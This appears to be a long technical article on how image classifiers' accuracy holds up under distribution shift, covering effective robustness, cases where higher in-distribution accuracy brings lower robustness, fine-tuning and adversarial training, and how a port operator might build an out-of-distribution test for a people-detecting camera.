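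*Effective robustness* is the difference between a model's shifted accuracy and the accuracy that the line for ordinary models predicts from its familiar score:

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

In an invented example, the line uses in-distribution accuracy to predict out-of-distribution accuracy of 65% for model A and 76% for model B. A actually scores 75% and B 76%, so A has an effective robustness of 10 points and B of zero. Effective robustness helps a researcher judge whether a training method works. A buyer who cares only about accuracy on the two tests should still choose B, because it makes fewer errors on both.

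A method can raise effective robustness while lowering a model's accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues tested networks on neighbouring video frames and counted an answer as right only if the network also got the hardest nearby frame right. Networks trained to resist deliberate manipulation of their inputs averaged 6.7 points above the line. But their shifted accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower than that of comparable networks without this training, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy.

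Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, most methods intended to improve robustness did little against natural shifts. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Larger and more varied training sets helped most, but the gains were small and inconsistent. At best, they reduced the accuracy drop on the rebuilt test from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5.

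CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the web, seemed to be a larger exception. When it classified images without further training on the task, its out-of-distribution accuracy was well above the line for ordinary ImageNet models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traces this to the kind of data CLIP learned from and rules out the number of images as the cause.

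This comparison is flawed because it predicts CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift from its accuracy on ImageNet, which is in-distribution for the ordinary models but not for CLIP. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) instead bases the prediction on several in-distribution test sets, and CLIP's advantage over ordinary classifiers disappears. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) uses the usual measure and still finds CLIP models the most robust, although they lose some of their advantage after further training on ImageNet. The two results are compatible because effective robustness depends on which test sets the prediction is based on.

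When a model is trained on web-scale data, it is also unclear whether a test set meant to be out-of-distribution still is. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) avoids this question by comparing accuracy on two related test sets without calling either in-distribution. Similarly, a port operator can compare a detector's recall in dry weather with its recall in snow, even if nobody knows how many snowy yards were in the training data of the web-trained model the supplier built on.

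### Accuracy and the other measures of reliability

Corso and colleagues scored more than 500 models on five properties and found an R² below 0.2 for most pairs of properties, including in-distribution accuracy and robustness to shift. This result is compatible with the straight lines, because they define robustness as accuracy under the shift divided by in-distribution accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 60% and another from 90% to 67.5%. The second model is more accurate both in distribution and under the shift, yet both have a robustness of 0.75. The two accuracies can therefore lie on a perfect line even when in-distribution accuracy has no correlation with this ratio. Corso and colleagues did see linear trends in the animal and satellite images, but a wide scatter in the tissue images.

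Corso and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy under a shift better than accuracy under another shift did. In Wenzel and colleagues' study, other shifted data were the better predictor. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Wenzel and colleagues averaged over several real datasets where they could, while Corso and colleagues compared single shifts, one of which was artificial. Neither result would justify a developer testing a camera in rain and assuming that it also works in snow.

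Higher accuracy also does not guarantee that a model is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares accuracy with OOD detection in 56 models. More accurate models were better at OOD detection up to about 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the level of a standard network. Above that level, the relationship was very slightly negative.

### Newer models and other tasks

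Most of these experiments used photograph classifiers that are several years old. In newer work on other tasks, scores also usually fall under a shift, but the ranking of models is less dependable.

For object detection, *SULAND v2* (2026) tests networks that find surface landmines in images from drones and ground robots. Every detector scored lower on the shifted images. Most versions in the YOLO and RT-DETR families scored high on familiar images but were sensitive to the shift. RF-DETR-L retained the most accuracy, with its mean average precision falling from 0.880 to 0.799 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger versions within a family were not consistently better.

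*Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tests networks that draw road maps from camera or lidar data under corruptions such as fog and interference between sensors. The more accurate networks tended to be more robust, but all had fairly low robustness. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), object detectors that did well under one family of artificial corruptions also did well under another. A developer can therefore save some computing time by testing with only one family, but the result doesn't show that either family predicts performance in real weather.

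Evidence from chest X-rays is mixed on whether in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) takes networks trained on one large collection of X-rays and tests them on two others. It measures AUROC, the chance that a network scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. AUROC fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points on the other collections, and the networks based on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, kept their lead.

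The losses in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) are much larger. When networks trained on the PadChest collection were tested on images from two other collections, AUROC fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure based on precision and recall fell by more than 0.5 for every type of network. Precision depends on how common a disease is in the test set, so part of this drop may reflect a different mix of patients. The type of network that transferred best depended on the training collection.

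*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports that, of two standard networks for detecting a collapsed lung, the one that performed better on in-distribution X-rays performed worse on another dataset. Two networks and one disease are too few to show that in-distribution scores are useless in general, but they do show that a hospital relying on these scores can pick the wrong product.

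*OODBench* (2026) examined failures in large vision-language models, which take in images and text. The failure patterns on different samples of hard but ordinary photographs had correlations above 0.9 with one another, while the correlation between failures on hard photographs and on out-of-distribution ones was −0.65. These failures would not fit the explanation Recht and colleagues gave for their rebuilt tests, that the new images were slightly harder.

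### A high rank and a failing score

These studies concern two separate claims: that more accurate models tend to rank higher under a shift, and that a model keeps its accuracy under a shift. Suppose a buyer of ImageNet classifiers had set a pass mark of 80% accuracy. The best model in the tests by Recht and colleagues would have passed on the original images, where it scored 82.9%, but it scored only 72.2% on the new images. The model that ranked first on the new images beat it by less than 0.1 percentage points, so every model would have failed there, even though the ranking was almost unchanged.

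A close fit does not prevent this, because R² measures how near the points lie to a line, not how high the line is. R² can also exaggerate how well the ranking holds. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods of predicting accuracy under distribution shift, shows that a few outliers can produce a high R² even when the other points are poorly ordered. It recommends a rank correlation instead, which measures order better but also does not show whether a model meets the pass mark.

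The yard camera's limit of 1% missed people shows how much the level can matter. Suppose the accuracies of four cameras lie exactly on a probit line with a slope of 0.7 that passes through 50% on both axes. Miller and colleagues use this slope in a simulation, but nobody has measured the slope for snow.

| Miss rate in dry weather | Predicted miss rate in snow |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% |
| 0.5% | 3.6% |
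| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |

All four cameras meet the 1% limit in dry weather and rank in the same order in snow, but only the last one meets the limit in snow. To do so, a camera would have to miss no more than about 1 person in 2,250 in dry weather. By the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 6,700 dry encounters without a miss, compared with 299 if the operator tests in snow. To rely on dry tests, the operator also has to know the line relating dry-weather and snow miss rates, and somebody has to test several similar cameras in snow to draw it.

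Dry-weather scores can still help the operator choose which cameras to test in snow. If it has ten cameras and can test only three, the three with the best dry scores are a reasonable choice, as long as their lead is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. If all ten score between 99.5% and 99.9%, the operator might do better to pick three that fail on different people.

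## When higher in-distribution accuracy comes with lower robustness

Suppose a supplier trains the port's camera to tell people from stacks of crates. The shape of the object gives the right answer for 85% of images in any yard, since some people are far away or half hidden. All the training recordings come from one yard where people keep to the painted walkways and crates stand elsewhere, so the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of images there. In the port operator's yard, crates often block the walkways and people walk around them, so the background is right for only 30% of images.

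| Rule | Supplier's yard (familiar) | Operator's yard (shifted) | Passes at 90% on familiar data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 85% | 85% | No |
| Follow the background | 95% | 30% | Yes |

Using both clues would not help the network here. If the clues fail independently, they disagree on 18.5% of images from the supplier's yard, and the background is right in 77% of those disagreements. The most accurate rule on familiar data therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, which is the same as ignoring the shape. A 90% accuracy threshold on familiar data accepts this rule and rejects the shape rule, which works equally well in both yards.

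A real network may follow the background for some images and the shape for others. If it follows the background for a randomly chosen share *w* of images, its accuracies in per cent are

supplier's yard = 85 + 10 × *w*

operator's yard = 85 − 55 × *w*

Each percentage point of accuracy gained in the supplier's yard lowers accuracy in the operator's yard by 5.5 points. To reach 90% in the supplier's yard, the network has to classify half of the images by their background, which leaves it with 57.5% in the operator's yard. The two accuracies of such networks form a downward-sloping line when plotted against each other.

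The painted walkway is a *spurious feature*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions. More recordings from the same yard would not help, because the background would still predict the right answer 95% of the time.

The example shows that a falling line is possible, not that it is common. Wenzel and colleagues found none in 172 pairs of datasets.

### A falling line in tissue images

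Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because of the models they chose to compare. They re-examined Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images on which accuracy at the hospitals in the training data had been a poor predictor of accuracy at a new hospital.

They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points, or *seeds*. They retrained only the last layer of each network, which turns the extracted features into a verdict of tumour or no tumour. For each network, they used ten new seeds and trained for between one and ten *epochs*, or passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 classifiers (10 networks × 10 seeds × 10 training lengths).

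Ordinary training tends to find similar solutions, so Teney and colleagues also trained a set of classifiers to differ. Each run trained 24 versions of the last layer together and minimised

total loss = classification loss + 10 × similarity penalty

The penalty is high when two versions respond to the same features, so training pushes them to rely on different ones. Training with this penalty produced another 24,000 classifiers with a much wider range of accuracies.

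Among the ordinary classifiers built on one pretrained network, the new seeds made little difference, but longer training tended to raise accuracy slightly at the familiar hospitals and lower it at the new one. This inverse relationship was much clearer once the diverse classifiers were added. Often, accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the familiar ones up to a point, then fell as familiar accuracy increased further.

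Teney and colleagues show these results in scatter plots and don't give an overall figure for the size of the effect. The ordinary classifiers' in-distribution accuracies differed so little that the pattern is sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that higher in-distribution accuracy can come with lower robustness on real medical images, but weaker evidence that ordinary training loses much accuracy this way.

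### How earlier comparisons hid it

The choice of models to compare can hide a negative relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Suppose longer training raises the in-distribution accuracy of each of two networks by one point but lowers their accuracy at a new hospital by four points.

| | After 1 epoch: familiar / new hospital | After 10 epochs: familiar / new hospital |
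|---|---|---|
| Network A | 96% / 78% | 97% / 74% |
| Network B | 96% / 68% | 97% / 64% |

A researcher who tests only the finished networks may find two with the same in-distribution accuracy but a ten-point difference in accuracy at the new hospital. Plotted, such results form the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues reported, which doesn't show the accuracy lost during training. Teney and colleagues got the same vertical line from their own data when they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten pretrained networks together.

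Earlier studies mostly compared different network designs, which may not produce much variety because different designs often learn similar solutions. Some studies also discarded every model whose in-distribution accuracy was below the best. If higher robustness comes with somewhat lower in-distribution accuracy, this step removes the most robust models before anyone tests their robustness. The same would happen if a supplier sent the port operator only the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy.

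### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues then looked for the pattern in five other datasets. They used standard training methods and ten seeds, and tested the models after every epoch. They report inverse patterns "to different extent" on four of the datasets, but the individual results in their preprint are more mixed than readers might expect from that count.

| Task | Shifted test | Result |
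|---|---|---|
| Sort research abstracts into 172 subjects | Abstracts from another period | Clear trade-off |
| Tell two classes of bird apart | Bird and background pairings reversed | Clear trade-off |
| Recognise toxic online comments | The group with the lowest accuracy | Pronounced when the whole network is retrained, minimal when only the last layer is |
| Classify yearbook portraits as male or female | Portraits from another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
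| Predict whether a patient will return to hospital | Records from another period | Mostly rising |

Only the bird and portrait datasets involve image tasks. The bird dataset is synthetic, and its creators reversed the backgrounds on purpose, so it is not surprising that robustness falls there as in-distribution accuracy rises. The portraits are closer to an ordinary perception task. Their trade-off was small, but it appeared among the most accurate models, which are the ones a buyer is likely to choose between.

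### Underspecification and misspecification

A vertical line has a different cause from a falling line. It can result from *underspecification*, which means that the training data do not determine which of several equally accurate rules the network learns. For example, if shape and background each predicted the right answer 95% of the time in the supplier's yard, the training data would give no reason to prefer either. One random seed might produce a network that follows shape, and another might produce one that follows background. Choosing the network with the highest in-distribution accuracy would then neither improve robustness nor systematically reduce it.

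In the original example, the background is the better clue in the supplier's yard, so the training objective favours the wrong rule. Teney and colleagues call this *misspecification*. Choosing the network with the highest in-distribution accuracy then does harm, because that network depends most on the background.

Teney and colleagues prove a version of this tradeoff for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of features. Adding a spurious feature always reduces the error on familiar data, but it increases the error on shifted data if the feature's reliability changes enough between the two.

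They also suggest that the size of the shift determines the pattern. Mild shifts would produce a rising line, larger ones a vertical or falling line, and the most severe a flat line near zero. They call this ordering informal, and size alone cannot fully explain the pattern. A yard in heavy fog looks very different from the supplier's yard, but a model that relies on the background still works there if people keep to the walkways. A small change in where workers stack crates would make it fail.

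### Memorising wrong labels

People who label thousands of images make mistakes, and a large network can memorize those mistakes. Sanyal and colleagues show that this can also turn a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy into a negative one.

In one experiment, researchers trained nearly 400 networks to recognise five kinds of site in satellite images. They selected the images so that 90% matched a fixed pairing of site type and world region, which made region a spurious feature, and they set the label noise rate to 50%. The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy depended on the labels and on how closely the networks fitted them.

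| Training | Relationship between familiar and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels, learned completely | Falling |
| Correct labels, learned completely | Rising |
| Noisy labels, not learned completely, for instance because training stopped early | Rising, but less clearly |
| Noisy labels, no link between region and site | Almost none |

This happens because nothing about an object can justify a wrong label. If someone has labelled a stack of crates as a person, the network can fit that label only by using some accidental detail, such as a puddle next to the crates. It then gives each such detail a little weight in later decisions. Suppose the network recognises a person with a margin of 10 units of evidence, and in another yard each irrelevant detail counts 0.25 units against the right answer. Thirty details reduce the margin by 7.5, which leaves the answer right, but fifty reduce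 it by 12.5, and the network misses the person.

More data can make this worse, because the same error rate produces more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with 20% wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. However, they had designed the shift to act against the features each trained model used. As they turned the shift away from those features, the negative correlation between the two accuracies gradually became positive.

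The experiment's 50% label noise is also far higher than a supplier of safety equipment should accept, so the results do not show that a few wrong labels would reverse a ranking of cameras. They do give the port operator a reason to ask how the supplier checks its labels and whether it keeps training until the network reproduces every label.

When the labels were correct, the region alone did not cause models with higher in-distribution accuracy to be less robust. One likely reason is that a network has to recognise the site itself to fit the correct labels of exceptions, such as the 10% of images outside the pairing.

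### The chest tube and tests that hide the problem

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and the network used the tube as a clue. It could therefore do well on patients already being treated but miss the undiagnosed patients it is supposed to help.

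Testing the network on X-rays from another hospital might not expose this, because doctors there also treat collapsed lungs with tubes. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular out-of-distribution test sets have this fault. A test set can reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature only if the feature misleads the network on that set. According to the earlier workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one sufficient condition is that the feature's link with the right answer reverses or weakens enough.

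The yard example shows what "weak enough" means. Suppose the operator tests the cameras in a third yard, where the background is right 90% of the time. The accuracy of a network that follows the background for a share *w* of images is then

third yard = 85 + 5 × *w*

The line now rises. Nearly every network scores slightly lower than in the supplier's yard, but the ranking stays the same, as in many of the studies that found rising lines. The network that relies entirely on the background still ranks first, at 90%. The test would reveal this weakness only if the background were right less than 85% of the time.

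Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading test sets and found that in most of them, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They conclude that such sets are unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious features, and recommend looking for events that break familiar patterns, such as a pandemic. According to Stanford HAI, they also advise researchers to prefer test sets without this correlation and to avoid averaging results over several datasets.

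That is sensible for researchers who want to know whether a training method removes spurious features, but a buyer wants to know how the camera will perform in a particular yard. If the background predicts the correct label 90% of the time in that yard, relying on it raises average accuracy there. The operator should still worry about the other 10%, because those cases may include a person who is away from the walkway and in the tractor's path.

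### Looking inside an average

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy for part of the test set falls. Suppose 80% of the people in a test are standing and 20% are crouching. One camera detects 80% of both groups, while another detects 95% of those standing and 60% of those crouching. The second has higher overall recall, 88% compared with 80%, but it misses twice as many crouching people.

To find such groups, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). They then used a program called OODSelect to search for the examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. The table gives the share of each shifted test set in the largest group found where accuracy on familiar data and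 accuracy on the group had a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test set | Share in the group |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 47% |
| Tissue images from two new hospitals | 41% and 27% |
| Photographs of objects from another collection | 30% |
| Wild animals at a new camera location | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 6% |

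For chest X-rays, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on shifted images was 0.86 over all 71,433 shifted images, but −0.60 in a selected group of 55,000. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports, for example, that models with better overall diagnosis did worse on patients with disease of the membrane around the lungs or with an enlarged central chest cavity.

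Several checks suggest that the groups are not just a product of chance. OODSelect chose the examples using one set of models, and the correlation remained negative across other models not used in the selection. It was weaker but still negative when those other models had different network designs. Random selections of the same size still showed a positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the groups do not simply consist of difficult images.

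But the program searched for a falling line, so the percentages do not estimate how often a buyer would encounter one by chance. The groups can also be hard to recognise. In the large X-ray group, 68% of images had a label for certain disorders of the lung membrane, compared with 61% of the whole test set. A hospital could not use such a small difference to identify the patients at risk. The paper's claim about the rising line also became more cautious between versions. The preprint says the line is "often" a result of combining unlike examples, while Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues' published abstract says it "can be" one.

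By contrast, when vision-language models classified the images without further training, their correlations on the selected groups were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. The models had not been trained specifically on the familiar set, so both sets may have been unfamiliar to them, or their web training data may have included both.

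### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Suppliers usually start with a camera network already trained on a large and varied collection of images, then continue training it on their own recordings, which is called *fine-tuning*. This raises accuracy in the supplier's yard, but it can also damage what the network learned from the more varied data.

Teney and colleagues cite earlier work by Andreassen and colleagues, who found that pretrained networks had some effective robustness early in fine-tuning but had lost it by the end. The toxic-comment experiment shows a similar loss. When the whole network was retrained, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy usually peaked at different epochs. Retraining only the last layer caused almost no conflict between the two.

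*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains how fine-tuning can reduce robustness. The supplier's task needs a new last layer, which starts with random values. Its errors are large at first, and training reduces them partly by changing the earlier layers to suit it. These changes fit the supplier's images but not other kinds, so the new last layer does not match the old features on unfamiliar inputs.

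Averaged over ten test datasets, fine-tuning the whole network gave accuracy 2 percentage points higher on in-distribution data than retraining the last layer alone, but 7 points lower under a shift. Kumar and colleagues propose training the last layer first and then the whole network. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on in-distribution data and 10 points under a shift, so at least in these tests, much of the drop in accuracy under a shift came from the order of training.

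Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, offer another remedy. A network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. They average each weight before and after fine-tuning:

final weight = (1 − α) × pretrained weight + α × fine-tuned weight

The network is unchanged when α is 0 and fully fine-tuned when α is 1. This averaging improved on earlier methods by 4 to 6 percentage points in accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. The result is still a single network, so it runs no more slowly in the vehicle.

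Averaging requires a choice of α, and choosing it by accuracy on familiar images alone may give a poor value. If that accuracy is nearly the same at α = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the supplier needs to test on shifted images to decide between them. The port operator can ask for test results from before and after fine-tuning, since a supplier that has kept both networks can compare them with little extra work.

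### Adversarial training

The second training conflict concerns *adversarial* inputs, which are images that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training defends against them by searching for the most damaging small change to each training image and teaching the network to answer correctly anyway. Networks trained this way usually lose accuracy on unaltered images.

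Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a case where this loss is unavoidable. One strong feature agrees with the right answer 95% of the time. Many weak features each carry only a trace of information, but together they give the answer almost perfectly. An attacker cannot change the strong feature enough to matter, but can shift every weak feature slightly and so reverse its meaning. If a classifier errs on a share δ of unaltered inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

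0.95 / 0.05 × δ = 19 × δ

A classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered inputs can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. At 99.9%, the limit falls to 1.9%. As in the yard example, the most accurate rule relies on the clues that are easiest to disrupt.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

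error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that a network classifies correctly but that an attacker could push across the boundary between two answers. Adding it to the error on unaltered images gives the error under attack. Suppose one network has a 5% error on unaltered images and a 40% boundary error, and another has 15% and 20%. The second is less accurate on unaltered images but has a lower error under attack, 35% compared with 45%. Zhang and colleagues train networks on a weighted sum of terms for these two errors, so the developer can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness.

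Later work questioned whether this tradeoff is unavoidable for real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets. The distances were larger than the attacker's changes could bridge, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust on those images, even if current training does not find one. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan et al., 2020) attributed part of the tradeoff to a shortage of training data and showed that extra unlabelled images can reduce the tradeoff.

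Training for robustness still lowers in-distribution accuracy, though by less than it used to. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports a network with about 94% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 74% under adversarial attack. The best conventionally trained networks exceed 99% on the ordinary images.

Teney and colleagues treat adversarial inputs as an extreme distribution shift, but video-frame tests by Taori and colleagues showed that a defence against such inputs does not necessarily help with milder shifts. If the operator's main concern is fog, it should therefore not accept lower in-distribution accuracy in exchange for adversarial training. The exchange may be worthwhile if somebody might deliberately tamper with what the camera sees.

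### Size, frequency and whether the cost is necessary

The size of the loss varies widely between these studies. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7 points under a shift while raising it by 2 on familiar data, but the best models on the yearbook portraits showed only a small trade-off. Even a small loss could matter for a detector with a tight limit on missed people. None of these experiments measured missed encounters in a vehicle, so their figures cannot be applied directly to the yard.

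Teney and colleagues say that it is difficult to estimate how often higher in-distribution accuracy comes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. This pattern seems uncommon across whole test sets, and a buyer who knows nothing else should still expect the more accurate model to do better out of distribution. The pattern may be much more common within subsets of a test set, since OODSelect found a subset with it in every dataset it searched. A buyer usually cannot tell in advance whether it applies to a new product.

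In most of these cases, the trade-off comes from the data and the training method. On Camelyon17, methods that use extra knowledge about the task exceed both the best in-distribution and the best out-of-distribution accuracy that Teney and colleagues reached. Stopping training earlier or training the last layer before the rest of the network can also help.

New data can remove the conflict in the yard example too. If a share *s* of the training images comes from the operator's yard, the background indicates the correct answer in 95 − 65 × *s* per cent of the training images. Once *s* exceeds about 15%, this falls below 85%, and the most accurate rule uses shape. The supplier's score on the new mix is then 85%, so the camera fails the 90% threshold that it passed before. To pass on this mix, it has to recognise shapes better, perhaps with a sharper lens or more recordings of people who are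 far away.

The supplier also needs enough exceptions to check that a correction has worked. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting networks that rely on spurious features. The validation scores used to choose between the corrected networks greatly overstated their later test performance, probably because the validation data contained too few exceptions, in one case only two images. A network that guesses between two answers gets both images right a quarter of the time. If a supplier tries 20 such networks and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is over 99%.

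## Building an out-of-distribution test

The port operator can design its own test with enough exceptions, provided it decides which ones matter before recording starts. The work has six steps: list the conditions, compare them with the training data, choose the most important ones, gather data, check the labels, and keep the finished test set away from the developers.

The list starts with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the tractor is meant to work, including variations in light, weather, ground, clothing, posture and obstructions. The operator also adds conditions just outside the ODD that the tractors may meet anyway. Yard rules may forbid driving in snow, for example, but snow can start mid-journey. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody can specify an ODD completely, because engineers could describe each scene in ever finer detail, down to single pixels.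 Detail such as "rain after dark" is enough for planning recordings.

### Choosing conditions by harm and exposure

The operator then asks how often each condition occurs in the supplier's training recordings and estimates how much harm the condition could cause. The operator's 20 tractors encounter about 10,000 people a year. The operator multiplies that number by the condition's exposure (its share of encounters) and by the chance that a missed detection causes an injury. The result is the number of injuries to expect each year if the tractors failed to detect anyone in that condition. The figures below are invented.

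| Condition | Share of training recordings | Exposure | Chance that a miss injures | Injuries a year if the tractors missed everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight, person upright | 96% | 80% | 8% | 640 |
| Rain after dark | 0.5% | 3% | 20% | 60 |
| Reflective jacket under floodlights | 0.2% | 5% | 10% | 50 |
| Person crouching by a trailer | 0.1% | 0.5% | 60% | 30 |
| Snow | 0% | 0.05% | 20% | 1 |

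The possible harm is greatest in dry daylight, but the ordinary test already covers that condition well. Among the unfamiliar conditions, rain and reflective jackets have the highest priority. Crouching people are a tenth as common as people in reflective jackets under floodlights, but the possible harm is more than half as large. Snow matters least in this yard, although it is the only condition entirely absent from the training data.

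The last column ranks what is at stake. It doesn't predict injuries, because the miss rates are still unknown. Earlier evidence can change the order of testing. For example, two of the three cars in the night-time clothing trials never slowed for reflective strips, which is a good reason to test the jackets before testing in rain.

How unusual an image looks is a poor basis for choosing what to test. *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) calls the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data arbitrary and notes that distance from the training images often has little to do with difficulty. Two photographs of an object from different angles may share few pixel values and both be easy to recognise, while a network may misclassify an adversarial image that is almost identical to the original. The operator therefore needs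 to know how many people the camera misses in a condition that makes up 0.5% of the training recordings, whether or not that condition counts as out-of-distribution.

The training data may also include more than the supplier's own recordings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of an out-of-distribution test requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights. If the supplier started from a network that someone else had trained on web images, the operator should ask which network it was.

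### Where shifted data can come from

Waiting for rare conditions can take too long. With five encounters a year in snow, the fleet would need about 60 years to reach the 299 that the zero-failure bound requires for a 1% limit. The operator has five other options and can combine some of them.

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sites or devices held out from training | X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training images | Many things change at once, so the cause of a failure is unclear |
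| Recordings selected for a rare condition | Neck scans of older accident patients | Few cases, in unnatural proportions |
| Artificial corruptions | ImageNet-C, photographs with added noise, blur or weather | They change the picture but not what happens in the scene |
| Simulation | Bird pictures with computer-swapped backgrounds | A failure may come from the artificial image itself |
| Staged track tests | Mannequins in reflective clothing on a night-time crosswalk | Few runs in a tidy scene |

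Held-out sites include differences that nobody thought to list, and the supplier only has to keep one yard's recordings out of training. However, the supplier has to set that yard aside before pooling and splitting the data. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, warns that pooling several hospitals' data before a random split is not external validation, even though the test set then covers all of them.

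*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that looks for fractures in neck scans. Its external test used older accident patients, 50 with a fracture and 50 without. The network found about the same share of fractures as before (86% compared with 85%), but its specificity, the share of patients without a fracture whom it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%. With 50 such patients, the true specificity could plausibly lie between about 56% and 81%. The even mix of cases also inflates precision. After any test enriched with rare cases, the operator therefore has to recalculate precision for its own yard.

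Simulation lets the tester change one thing at a time. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used a simple form of it, replacing the land and water backgrounds in an existing set of bird pictures with urban or rural scenes. A full driving simulator can also stage scenes that would be too dangerous with real people. But Abrecht and colleagues list synthetic images as a source of mismatch with the real world, so the operator should first simulate some dry-weather encounters it has also recorded. If the camera's miss rate differs between the simulated and recorded versions, its results in simulated snow are hard to interpret.

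On a track, the tester uses the real camera and knows exactly where the mannequin stands. The night-time clothing trials exposed a failure that road recordings might never have isolated, but they included at most three runs per condition and car. To cover an ODD, Abrecht and colleagues prefer varied real-world recordings to track or synthetic data, because the recordings also capture random details that no one specified.

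A sensible test for this yard would combine staged encounters, using the operator's own jackets and floodlights, with snow recordings from a northern port. Artificially corrupted images could cover a dirty or badly focused lens with little effort.

### What held-out hospitals reveal

Medicine has the best record of tests at held-out sites, because hospitals differ in their scanners, procedures and patients. An early example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays to test networks across three hospital systems. According to Bell and colleagues, such networks had picked up physical features of the scanner that did not carry over to new hospitals. A random split of data from one hospital can't expose this problem.

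Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies that tested diagnostic networks both internally and on an external dataset. Of the 86 networks, 70 (81%) did worse externally. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss, so a buyer can't predict it from, say, the size of the training set.

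These shares are not the odds for a new product, because the studies covered different diseases and used different measures. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that publication bias may have affected which results appeared. They advise caution about networks that did better externally, because data may have leaked into training or the external set may be unrepresentative. Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that one such dataset, of breast ultrasound images, contained "very straightforward examples", so a held-out site does not necessarily provide a harder test.

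Newer results point mostly the same way, with exceptions. The table gives each network's AUROC, for which 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Detect pancreatic cancer | 0.997 and 0.999 | 0.920 |
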